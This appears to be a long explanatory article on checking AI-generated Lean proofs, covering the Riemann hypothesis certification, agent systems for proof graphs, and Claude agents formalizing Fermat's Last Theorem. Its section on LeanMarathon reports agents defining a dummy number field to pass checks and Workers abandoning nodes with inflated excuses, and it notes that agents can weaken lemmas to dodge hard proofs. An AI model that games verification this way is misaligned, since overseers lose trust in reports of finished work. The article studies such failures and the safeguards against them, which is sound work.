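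Dozens of people compiled the code. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, they all got the same export file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of the checks, also rebuilt the project on a machine without a network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the result matched byte for byte. The matching files mean that people running different checkers were testing the same proof.

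To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Rute had wanted trusted files like this for famous open problems. Checks with Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, showed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in this file.

Several programs then checked the exported proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche took just over 3 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. The five main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms.

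It is less clear whether the Lean kernel itself had checked the full export. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, Sutherland's log still showed the kernel's run on the full export as unfinished. The kernel had accepted each module separately by then, and somebody else may have completed the full run. Either way, other checkers had accepted the whole export.

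Using several checkers helps because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. It wouldn't help if the mistake were in the logic they all implement. The joint statement addresses this problem by pointing to con-leche and a related checker, con-ron. Both come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

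#### What nobody has read

No person has read the whole proof. Alpöge estimates that the argument in ordinary language fills more than 250,000 pages, and says he released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains some of the methods.

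The certification covers the Riemann hypothesis, and Sutherland's comparison of all five main theorems also covers a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. It doesn't cover the broader conjectures about other L-functions. No one compared the thousands of intermediate lemmas with sentences in English, so a mathematician who wanted to use one elsewhere would have to work out what it means.

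In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, a group interested in AI safety bet that within a year somebody would publish an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that Comparator missed. They also bet that at least two experienced Lean programmers would discuss the proof, but that nobody would find the mistake for at least 48 hours. The communities certified Alpöge's proof of the main theorem after about a day, which would not have been long enough to rule out a flaw of that kind.

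But they used much more than Comparator. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, either Mathlib's statement must contain a mistake that experts missed, or several separately written checkers, two of which have correctness proofs, must all have accepted an invalid proof. Sutherland put the chance of an error at "approximately zero", which seems fair. The bet also includes proofs with subtly wrong statements, which are much more likely when a new proof and its statement have the same author.

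According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Which nodes need a reader?

Machines can run all the validity checks on every node, and the Riemann proof suggests that repeating the kernel's work takes little computing time. Nanoda ran for 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is less than a second of one thread's time per module. That excludes compiling the code, which a project has to do anyway.

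Reading statements takes much longer, and how many a person needs to read depends on what the project is for. If Root two is fully proved and people care only whether it is true, they need to read only its statement and the definitions in it. The statement doesn't mention even numbers, so a mistake in the definition of parity couldn't make it false. Even if every lemma below it differed slightly from its English version, the theorem would still hold. This is why a one-line statement was enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

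People need to read more before Root two is fully proved, because an open lemma may still turn out to be false or too weak. A mathematician should read each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if a definition it uses changes. A mathematician should also read the statement of a finished lemma that people want to move into Mathlib or cite in a paper, because its new users will rely on that statement.

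Programs can suggest where to start by listing nodes whose proofs don't use the expected lemmas and by trying to derive known consequences from a statement. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland used the second method on the Riemann proof, checking whether it also gave statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. For Root two, a useful test would be to derive that (7/5)² isn't 2. The correct version gives this immediately, but the version with natural numbers can't, because it treats 7/5 as 1. A reader who saw the test fail would know which symbol to check.

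## How do AI systems work on such graphs?

In the simplest arrangement, one AI system drafts the graph, another tries to prove its nodes, and people repair whatever is left. In 2026, several research groups published systems in which agents (AI systems that work through many steps with tools) write the graph and revise it as they find mistakes. An agent that can revise the graph can also make its own task easier by weakening a lemma, so these systems need rules about who may change a statement and which changes to keep.

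### Filling in a plan under human supervision

Zhu and colleagues tried the simple arrangement on Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives. Mathlib had the theorem only in one-dimensional settings. They wanted a version for functions between vector spaces of any dimension, with an exact formula for the error:

f(x + h) = Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ (1/k!) Dᵏf(x)[h, …, h] + (1/(n−1)!) ∫₀¹ (1−s)ⁿ⁻¹ Dⁿf(x + sh)[h, …, h] ds

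Here Dᵏf is the kth derivative of f, and the integral is the error left after the first n terms.

GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, wrote a proof in English and turned it into a Lean file, with a LeanArchitect tag on each intermediate lemma and `sorry` in place of each proof. Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, then tried to supply the missing proofs. The researchers used the graph to see which nodes were still unproved, had GPT-5 Pro revise the plan, and ran Aristotle again. Aristotle proved all but three nodes.

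The remaining failures came from a mistake in the statements. They concerned functions on an interval and used `deriv`, Lean's ordinary derivative, where they needed `derivWithin`, which uses only points in the interval. The two can differ at the endpoints. For example, the function that equals x between 0 and 1 and equals 0 everywhere else has slope 1 at 0 within the interval, but its slope from the left is 0. It therefore has no ordinary derivative there, and `deriv` gives 0 when there is no derivative. Because of this mistake, some of the lemmas were false and could not be proved. The researchers corrected the statements and proved the last lemmas by hand.

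The graph showed which nodes had failed but not why. Aristotle returned little more than a list of unsolved nodes, so GPT-5 Pro had no explanation of the failures to work from, and asking for a better plan didn't reliably fix the cause. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a prover should also return counterexamples or identify missing lemmas.

#### Letting the agent correct a statement

In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that can correct statements itself. It combines Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with tools for running Lean, searching Mathlib and consulting other AI models. A mathematician and a Lean expert worked with the agent to formalize the mathematician's preprint on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound the integral of a product of functions.

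The nodes of their blueprint were definitions, lemmas and the final theorem, and `\uses` lists defined the arrows. The two experts could edit the blueprint or write hints. When a lemma failed, the agent could split it, add a missing lemma, change the statement, or ask another model for a different plan. Lean checked the proofs, but Liu and colleagues don't describe a fixed test that a changed statement had to pass.

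One lemma covered the trivial case of a space with dimension 0. The inequality didn't follow as written, so the agent added the assumption that a parameter β is 0 and left a comment explaining the change. This may well be the right repair. But an extra assumption makes a lemma weaker, and an agent could add one to avoid proving a hard lemma, so somebody has to check that the lemma is still strong enough for its purpose.

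The collaboration produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work, and the agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. There was no comparison run, so we don't know how long the experts would have taken without the agent or the blueprint.

The agent is better known for solving all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a very hard undergraduate contest in North America. Liu and colleagues describe the blueprint only for the Brascamp–Lieb project, so the Putnam result isn't evidence that blueprints help. The agent solved four problems without its tool for writing informal proofs and eleven with it. It solved the remaining problem after handing the key lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context, on a budget of about $1,000 instead of the usual $50.

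### What happens to a lemma that fails?

#### Disproving it or splitting it

In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the planner gets the kind of feedback that the Taylor experiment lacked. One model writes a graph in which each node is a Lean definition or lemma with an English description, and the last node is the target theorem. A prover then works on each lemma separately and is given only that lemma and the nodes it lists as dependencies. In the √2 blueprint, a prover working on Root two would be given Parity, Square and Lowest terms, but not Product.

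If the prover can't prove a lemma, it can try to disprove it. If that fails too, it must write a report that diagnoses either a wrong statement or a proof that is too hard, and suggests a repair. Another model reads these results and revises the graph.

For one Putnam problem, the graph included a lemma that every non-decreasing function on the natural numbers satisfying f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power, f(n) = nᵏ. The prover disproved this with the function that is always 0, which is not a power because every power equals 1 at n = 1. The next version of the graph added the assumption f(1) = 1.

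Another lemma was true but too hard to prove in one go. Under this lemma, a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots has more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but in its report it split the argument into cases. If at most two coefficients were nonzero, the polynomial would be either X⁵ alone or X⁵ + aXᵏ, with k equal to 0, equal to 1, or at least 2. The planner made a lemma for each case, and the prover proved them all on its next pass.

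False lemmas were common. On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems written in Lean, the prover disproved at least one proposed lemma in 292 problems, or 43 percent. This is a lower bound on the share of plans with a false lemma, because the prover can't disprove every false lemma.

The planner can rewrite any statement except the target theorem. A program compares the target with the original, ignoring only spaces and line breaks, and rejects the graph if they differ. It also rejects added axioms, loops, and nodes that don't lead to the target. A finished proof carries over to the next version if its statement and the nodes it relies on are unchanged. Otherwise the node can become open again.

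Goedel-Architect solved 508 of the 672 problems, or 75.6 percent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download. For each problem, it started with one graph and revised it up to 16 times. The reported rates for two earlier systems, Hilbert and AxProverBase, were 70.0 and 54.7 percent. Goedel-Architect cost $294 in total, while Chung and colleagues estimate that a single run of Hilbert costs about $163,000. Much of that difference could come from model prices, since Hilbert used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

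#### Keeping several plans at once

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph that can hold more than one plan for proving the same theorem. It has a node for each goal, which is a statement to prove, and a node for each decomposition, which is a way of deriving a goal from a set of lemmas. A goal needs only one successful decomposition, but a decomposition needs all its lemmas. Square, for example, could have one decomposition that uses Product and another based on writing an odd n as 2k + 1 and calculating n², and proving the lemmas of either would be enough.

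LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. If this fails, it proposes a decomposition, which has to pass three tests:

- Lean must accept a proof of the goal from the proposed lemmas, with `sorry` allowed only in the lemmas themselves.
- A program checks that the new arrows don't create a loop.
- A language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal, and likely to lead to a proof.

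If a decomposition fails, LEAP goes back and tries another with different lemmas. The target theorem stays fixed as the root of the graph.

Lean can't replace the language model that reviews decompositions, because a decomposition can be valid but useless. When Kung and colleagues ran LEAP without the reviewer on one hard Putnam problem, the system unfolded the definitions in a goal to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back up and arrived at the original goal. Lean accepted this because any statement follows from itself, and LEAP treated the copy as a new goal and repeated the same steps until its budget ran out. LEAP failed in all eight attempts without the reviewer but succeeded within two attempts with it. A single theorem doesn't show how often the reviewer makes the difference.

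Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved all 12 Putnam problems from 2025. It also solved 42 of the 60 in Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle solved 29 of those 60, and Numina-Lean-Agent solved 36.

### Formalizing a research paper with LeanMarathon

Competition problems in these benchmarks come with a Lean statement, so a program can keep the target fixed. Formalizing a research paper first requires translating its theorems into Lean, along with any definitions that Mathlib lacks. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this whole task to four types of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The input is the text of the paper and a separate file listing the theorems to prove.

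All the agents work on one Lean file with LeanArchitect tags. The file's lemmas and theorems are the graph's nodes, each with a Lean statement, an English statement and an English proof. Every agent can use the definitions, but they are not nodes, and the graph doesn't track which lemmas depend on them.

#### Reviewing the statements before proving anything

An agent called the Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the first version of the file, with placeholders for all the proofs. It is instructed to divide the argument so that correcting one wrong statement requires as few other changes as possible.

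The Target-Reviewer then compares the versions of each target theorem in the separate file, the English blueprint, and the Lean code. It can't edit anything. If the versions differ in meaning, it files an issue, and an agent called the Refiner repairs the blueprint, using the paper as a reference. The review repeats until the Target-Reviewer has no objections. Other agents start proving lemmas only after that.

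#### Proving from the bottom up

The work then proceeds in rounds:

1. A program finds every unproved node whose dependencies have all been proved, and assigns each one to its own Worker.
2. The Worker checks the Lean statement against the English one and against what later lemmas need from it. Where possible, it also looks for a quick counterexample.
3. If the statement seems right, the Worker edits the English text to match it exactly and then tries to prove it. It can add helper lemmas just before the node but can't change the node's Lean statement, because the editing tool refuses.
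4. A finished proof goes through seven automatic checks. If the Worker finds a defect instead, it files an issue.
5. The Refiner repairs the defects. If an existing proof still compiles after a repair, the Refiner has to leave it exactly as it was, and otherwise it replaces the whole proof with a placeholder.

LeanMarathon therefore assigns work more cautiously than leanblueprint, which would let people work on Product, Square and Root two at the same time. LeanMarathon would assign Product first, then Square, then Root two. Fewer agents can work at once, but no Worker spends time on a proof that relies on an open lemma.

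#### What the seven checks compare

The file must compile with no warnings except those about `sorry`. Each node needs a title, an English statement and an English proof. Its label must be unique and match its Lean name, and the node must be the same kind of item (lemma or theorem) in the text and the code. The last two checks concern the graph: the English proof must cite exactly the lemmas that the Lean proof uses, and each lemma must be used in a later result.

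Suppose a Worker proves Square in one line from Mathlib, without Product. It would have to delete the citation of Product from the English proof to keep the text consistent with the code. Nothing would then use Product, so the last check would reject the change. A correct shortcut can therefore fail until the Refiner reorganizes the blueprint. Zhang and colleagues accept this strictness because unused lemmas are a typical sign that an agent has drifted from the paper's argument.

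These checks compare which lemmas the text and the code use, not what the statements mean. Because Workers edit the English to match the Lean, the two can agree even if neither matches the paper, and only the agents' reviews check them against it.

Those reviews missed at least one serious mistake. Lean gives certain limits of real numbers the value 0 when they are really infinite, so one of the target theorems didn't say what it should. The agents corrected it in round 26 of a 40-round run, long after the Target-Reviewer had approved the targets. The fix was needed, but it also shows that the Refiner can change the meaning of a target late in a run. In the workflow Zhang and colleagues describe, the Target-Reviewer works only before proving starts, and none of the seven checks compares a target with the separate file. Anyone who wants to use the result should therefore compare the final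 statement with the paper.

#### Results and a faked number field

Zhang and colleagues ran LeanMarathon three times, on two 2026 papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős. It proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. The model use cost about $1,070. In the run on a paper about irrational sums, 44 of 58 Workers produced a proof that passed the checks.

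That run also revealed a gap in the published proof. For a chosen index R, the argument requires aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n in a block that ends at R + 1, but the paper's assumptions guarantee this at R + 1 but not at R. A Worker reported the unjustified step, and the Refiner repaired it by weakening an earlier lemma.

Aristotle failed on both papers after running for more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other. The comparison doesn't show that the graph caused the difference in results, because the two systems use different models and organize their work differently. Another AI system, Math Inc.'s agent Gauss, had already formalized one of the theorems.

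In a fourth attempt, the agents tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which needs a lot of algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks. LeanMarathon forbids axioms, so the agents couldn't openly assume the missing results. Instead, they defined a number field as a dummy record with placeholder values. This passed all seven checks but proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy record didn't have. Openly assuming the missing results, as Buzzard plans to do with Mazur's theorem, would have been more honest.

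### Freezing approved statements in FormaTheoria

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is spread over hundreds of papers and books, so a complete blueprint would be hard to write in advance. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the graph as it works. The system takes a theorem from the literature and translates its statement into Lean. When this turns out to require another definition or theorem, the system stops to find and formalize that one, then resumes.

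Each main node is a definition or theorem from the literature together with its Lean version. The Lean version is a candidate until it passes Lean's checks and a separate AI review against the source. Once the system approves a definition, it freezes the whole definition. Once it approves a theorem, it freezes only the statement, and agents may replace the proof if the code still compiles. Definitions get the stricter rule because changing one can alter the meaning of later statements.

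The one exception arises when two books define the same object differently, so that Lean can't apply a theorem from one to the object in the other. An agent called the Reconciler then compares the sources and usually tries to connect the two definitions with a new lemma. It may revise an approved statement only with explicit authorization, and all existing code that depends on the statement must still compile.

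If the prover can't prove a theorem directly, it splits the task into helper lemmas and abandons those that seem hopeless. If it finds a missing result or a conflict, it passes the problem to the relevant part of the system. Problems that the agents can't resolve go to a person.

In about seven months, the system produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. The code covers the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group of odd order is solvable, and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, a later step in the classification of finite simple groups. People supplied three sources, and the system found twelve more. The Bender–Suzuki theorem depends on a chain of declarations 458 steps deep, although half of the declarations beneath it are at most two steps from the bottom.

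In a test on ten definitions and theorems, the system translated six correctly without review, nine when it received a reviewer's diagnosis, and all ten after it had also improved the reviewer's instructions. Ten items are too few to estimate an error rate, but four mistakes without review are a good reason not to freeze a statement just because it compiles.

### Restricting the edits themselves

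A model that can rewrite a whole file can damage parts that were already correct. Khrulev (2026), in *BlueprintRepair*, limits the model to ten operations on the graph, and a program carries them out. The nodes are the Lean definitions and theorems of a LeanArchitect graph. The model can do the following:

- weaken a statement, strengthen its assumptions or rewrite it
- split a node
- add or remove an arrow
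- delete a false or unused node
- write a proof for one node
- stop and declare the graph unrepairable

Suppose the Product node falsely states that if m × n is even, then m and n are both even. The model could submit a new statement for Product, and the program would change only that node. If the model submitted a new statement for Root two, the target, the program would reject it before changing anything.

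After each step, Lean compiles the result and a fixed prover tries the open nodes. The system accepts a repair only if it meets five conditions:

1. The whole file compiles.
2. The target and all its prerequisites have proofs.
3. The statement of the target is unchanged, and there are no forbidden shortcuts.
4. No node contains a statement that Lean has already refuted.
5. For every proved node v, Actual(v) ⊆ Declared(v).

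In the last condition, Actual(v) is the set of blueprint nodes that the Lean proof of v uses, and Declared(v) is the set of nodes with an arrow into v. If the proof of Square uses Product but the arrow is missing, Lean still accepts the proof, while BlueprintRepair rejects the repair. This rules out the forgotten `\uses` that can make a hand-marked node turn dark green too early. BlueprintRepair allows extra arrows, so it would accept a proof of Square that doesn't use Product, whereas LeanMarathon would not.

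If a node fails, the model receives Lean's feedback and can try another operation, up to eight times for most graphs.

#### Do typed edits help?

Khrulev built 142 broken graphs from competition problems, each with at most eight nodes. He compared the ten operations with two freer methods, in which the model either wrote search-and-replace patches or rewrote the whole file. The model, the information it received and the limit on the number of steps were the same each time. These are the numbers of graphs that each method repaired:

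| Model | Typed operations | Patches | Whole-file rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 104 | 109 | 104 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 84 | 88 | 84 |

The differences are too small to show that any method repairs more graphs, but typed operations were cheaper. With DeepSeek, patches cost 1.3 times as much per repaired graph, and rewrites cost about twice as much. Within 10,000 tokens of output per graph, typed operations repaired 103 graphs, compared with 90 and 87 for the other methods.

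All three methods protected the target. The program refused three typed operations that would have changed it, and 12 of the rewritten files no longer contained it and failed the check afterwards. A project that lets its agents edit freely can therefore get the same protection by checking at the end that the target is unchanged, although more attempts are wasted.

DeepSeek was much better at repairing a faulty plan than at finding a hard proof. Using typed operations, it repaired 79 of the 91 graphs that had one wrong statement, node or arrow. It finished only 16 of the 39 graphs in which the plan was correct but a proof was missing. Khrulev had chosen those 39 because the fixed prover couldn't finish them.

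### How do the acceptance rules compare?

| System | Who may change a statement | What a change must pass | What protects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | The agent and the human experts | Lean checks proofs, but there is no fixed test for statements | The human experts |
| Goedel-Architect | The planning model | Lean, plus checks for axioms, loops and unused nodes | A program compares it with the original |
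| LEAP | No agent rewrites a goal, but a new decomposition can propose different lemmas | Lean, a check for loops and an AI review | It is the fixed root of the graph |
| LeanMarathon | The Refiner | Seven automatic checks | An AI review before proving starts |
| FormaTheoria | Agents may change candidates, and the Reconciler may change some approved statements | Lean and an AI review against the source | Approval freezes it, with limited exceptions |
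| BlueprintRepair | The model, through typed operations | Five conditions, including a check for missing arrows | A program refuses any change |

A program can protect the target completely when somebody has supplied it in Lean. LeanMarathon and FormaTheoria start from English, so they have to rely on AI reviewers to get the target right in the first place.

Every system gives the intermediate lemmas less protection, which matters mainly if the proof is incomplete or people want to use a lemma elsewhere.

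### Does the graph itself help?

Kung and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the graph. They compared LEAP with a version that used the same model and workflow but organized lemmas in a tree, so that one branch couldn't reuse a lemma from another. The graph version solved 42 of the 60 olympiad-style problems, and the tree version solved 34. The graph version did at least as well in every subject at both levels of difficulty. This is good evidence that sharing lemmas helps, although with only 60 problems, a repeat could give a noticeably larger or smaller gap. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having a plan, since the tree version also divided theorems into lemmas.

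The choice of model can matter more than the graph. On the same 60 problems, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 36 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model and Gemini as an adviser. That gain of 16 problems is twice the gain from LEAP's graph, so comparisons between systems that use different models are weak evidence of how much graphs help.

Chung and colleagues compared Goedel-Architect with other methods on 200 PutnamBench problems, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, throughout. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 13 when it had to write complete proofs in one go and 109 when it could use Lean and search Mathlib. Goedel-Architect solved 152 by its eighth revision and needed far fewer tokens to reach a given success rate, so the gain didn't come from a better model or simply from more computing. But Goedel-Architect also learns from failed attempts,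 while the other methods start each attempt afresh, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the feedback. On the full set of 672 problems, Goedel-Architect solved 200 with its first graphs and 508 after revisions.

Easier problems left less room for improvement. The same model with Lean and search solved 97.1 percent of a standard set of 244 high-school competition problems, and Goedel-Architect solved 99.2 percent.

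A graph also can't supply a missing mathematical idea. Goedel-Architect failed on nine competition problems in 4 to 12 runs each, then solved all nine when it started from English proofs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest of the system was the same, so the improvement came from the proofs, and probably from the stronger model that wrote them.

Agents that know which nodes are independent can work on them at the same time. In FormaTheoria's experiments, this cut the elapsed time by 76 percent on the theorems that Nie and colleagues tested.

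A dependency graph isn't enough to keep agents on course. An earlier version of LeanMarathon had one, but it worked on the irrational-sums paper for about twelve days, filed 137 issues, and ended with 26 gaps and none of the targets proved. The final version, which also had a graph, took about three days, filed 16 issues, and left no gaps. In the earlier version, the Refiner couldn't see the paper, so it responded to failed nodes by inventing lemmas that led away from the paper's argument. Workers could also give up on a node by claiming that its proof would be too long, and often did.

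Zhang and colleagues fixed both problems at once and conclude that both changes were necessary, but they didn't test either change alone, so the experiment can't establish this. They also say that, after watching early runs, they limited how long Lean may search for a proof, so the two versions may have differed in other ways too. The Refiner's access to the paper is still the more convincing explanation for the drift, because the people who examined the failed run found constructions in its blueprint that appear nowhere in the paper.

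## What did the AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem show?

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents took eleven days and finished in August. Buzzard noted on his blog, Xena, that the theorem was the last one without a formal proof on a list of 100 that had been a benchmark for 20 years.

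Anyone can download the proof, and Buzzard has checked it himself. The account of the run is harder to verify because it comes from Anthropic and the Columbia University group that built Prove2Me, the platform the agents used. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set out to try the formalization, belongs to both.

### How does an agent prove a node on Prove2Me?

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep each statement separate from its proofs instead of asking agents to fill in the `sorry`s in a shared set of files. They explain that with shared files, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a lemma whenever somebody changes it, and agents who edit the same file get in each other's way.

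A statement has its own "theorem card", which is a node in the platform's graph. The card holds a description in ordinary mathematical language, a list of imports, and the Lean statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Suppose the √2 blueprint were on Prove2Me, and the lemma Product had a card with the Lean name `odd_product` but no proof yet. An agent could still submit this proof of Square:

```lean
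import Mathlib
import Theorems.Thm_odd_product

theorem solution (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  by_contra hn
  have hodd : Odd n := Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mp hn
  have hprod : Odd (n * n) := odd_product n n hodd hodd
  rw [← sq] at hprod
  exact Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mpr hprod h
```

The second line imports the card for Product. The proof then supposes that n is odd, applies Product to n × n, and reaches a contradiction. The platform compiles the file and accepts it if `solution` has exactly the statement on Square's card and the file contains no `sorry` or new axiom. The agent must also upload an explanation of the proof in ordinary language.

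Chen and colleagues call a file like this a proof-sketch, because it relies on another theorem from the platform. Square stays open until somebody proves Product, and then the platform marks both as proved. "Proved" on Prove2Me is therefore closer to "fully proved" in a blueprint, and nobody has to type the mark. The arrows come from the imports, so there is no separate `\uses` list to maintain.

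Nobody can edit a card or a proof-sketch after submitting it, so Product will still mean the same thing when somebody proves it a week later. If Product is false, an agent can disprove it by submitting a proof of its negation, and somebody can post a corrected card. This happened when agents formalized the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. One agent's proof-sketch used a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch.

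An agent that needs work can look up the open cards beneath a goal, search the descriptions for results to reuse, and read other agents' posts in a discussion channel. The project leader can choose certain lemmas as milestones and fix their statements. Without milestones, Chen and colleagues warn, several agents may formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so nobody can combine their work.

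#### Who checks the statements?

Agents can post any statement that compiles, even if it is false or meaningless. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of proved statements were judged faithful to the intended mathematics. They require a person to confirm only the goal, the definitions it depends on and the milestones before a project opens. Agents can then add any number of other lemmas.

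To help people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each of these statements back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source. The person then compares the translation with the source. This comparison could catch the faulty version of Root two, in which Lean rounds a/b down to a whole number, but only if the agent mentions the rounding. If it wrote "(a/b)² ≠ 2", anyone who didn't look at the code would miss the mistake.

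### Eleven days in August

Claude agents had tried to formalize the theorem before. According to Anthropic, they had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved the work to Prove2Me and used a new harness (the software that runs the agents and gives them tools).

Dozens of agents, using an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens (pieces of words) of output. People wrote the one-line Lean statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics. They sometimes set priorities, as when Peng told the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

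Besides Mathlib, the agents built on earlier human work. The opening of the proof follows Buzzard's blueprint, and Anthropic credits 106 adapted files to his project and an older one on regular primes.

The rest follows the 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. As in Buzzard's blueprint, a counterexample would give a curve called the Frey curve, and Mazur's theorem shows that an object attached to it is irreducible. Wiles's argument, which starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Ribet's theorem then turns this form into one of a kind that doesn't exist, so there can't be a counterexample.

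Anthropic's timeline shows these parts closing at very different times:

| Day | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | The run starts, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top of the graph. |
| 2 | The agents have proved about 2,100 theorems. |
| 5 | They finish the case of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs. |
| 6 | They pass 10,000 theorems. |
| 7 | The count falls. |
| 8 | They prove the central step of Ribet's theorem, though other parts of it stay open. |
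| 11 (17 August) | They finish the Langlands–Tunnell theorem at 11:05 am and everything else by 10 pm. |

The count covers only theorems beneath the goal, so it fell on day 7 when the agents rearranged the graph. Such changes are likely under Prove2Me's rules, because an agent that wants to correct a statement has to post a new card. Once other proofs switch to the new card, the old one and everything that only it needed drop out of the count. A few statements seem to have gone through many versions, judging by the names agents gave them, such as "P2 v6".

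The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, so fewer than 3 percent went unused. That percentage is a poor measure of wasted effort because it leaves out failed proofs and lemmas that agents abandoned before proving them.

#### Reviewing each other's lemmas

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews caught several false statements early, although a single reviewer wasn't always enough. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma based on a general argument, but another worked through a specific case and found a counterexample. Nobody had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma, so little work was lost.

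The graph showed which lemmas the proof used, but identifying the overall argument still required reading the statements. A few hours after the agents finished Mazur's theorem, a human reviewer commented on which of Mazur's arguments they had used. An agent then reread the statements and concluded that the proof followed his 1977 paper, not the 1978 argument that the agent thought people usually cite.

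### How much have outsiders confirmed?

When the top node changed to "Proved", a team member asked in a chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This caution was justified because Prove2Me had compiled each proof against the statements of the cards it imported, but nobody had assembled the full proof.

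The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform. The agent described a plan in which each proof could use only Lean's three standard axioms and the statements it had imported. The test would also confirm that the graph had no loops and that every branch ended in a complete proof.

A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project. The agent had expected this to take about a week. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or any extra axiom. The build also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's, so readers who trust Mathlib's version don't have to check Anthropic's.

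The proof then passed Comparator and the second kernel, nanoda. Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster, but it published the changes and says they don't affect the rules nanoda uses to check proofs.

#### Buzzard's check

Buzzard, who leads the rival project, compiled the code himself, ran Comparator, and reported on Xena that "it checks out". The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores. His check is good evidence for most purposes, but Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, so a very strict sceptic might want somebody to repeat the check on hardware the company didn't provide.

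He also noticed that the new argument doesn't cover every exponent. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it is enough to prove it for 4 and every odd prime, because a solution for n gives a solution for any factor of n. Fermat proved the case of 4. The agents' work on Mazur's theorem shows that a Frey curve can't have a point of order p for any prime p ≥ 17, so their main argument starts there. The smaller odd primes are all regular, a technical condition that first fails at 37. Another team had already formalized the theorem for regular primes in Lean, so the two results together cover every odd prime.

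The evidence for Anthropic's claims therefore varies:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The code proves Fermat's Last Theorem. | Checks by Anthropic, and a separate compilation and Comparator run by Buzzard |
| It has about 13 million lines. | Buzzard gives over 13.4 million on Xena |
| A second kernel accepted it. | A report by Anthropic, which others can test on the public files |
| The run took eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics. | A report by Anthropic |
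| Agents produced about six billion tokens. | A report by Anthropic |
| Earlier attempts failed because agents lost track. | Reports by Anthropic and by DAPLab, whose members helped to build Prove2Me |

The claims in the last three rows may well be true, but checking the proof can't confirm them, because a Lean file doesn't record who suggested an idea or how many attempts came before it.

Many AI-written proofs have had less scrutiny than this one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Buzzard discussed OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. About 45 percent of them came with some Lean code, but nobody had systematically run the tests he recommends for AI-written code.

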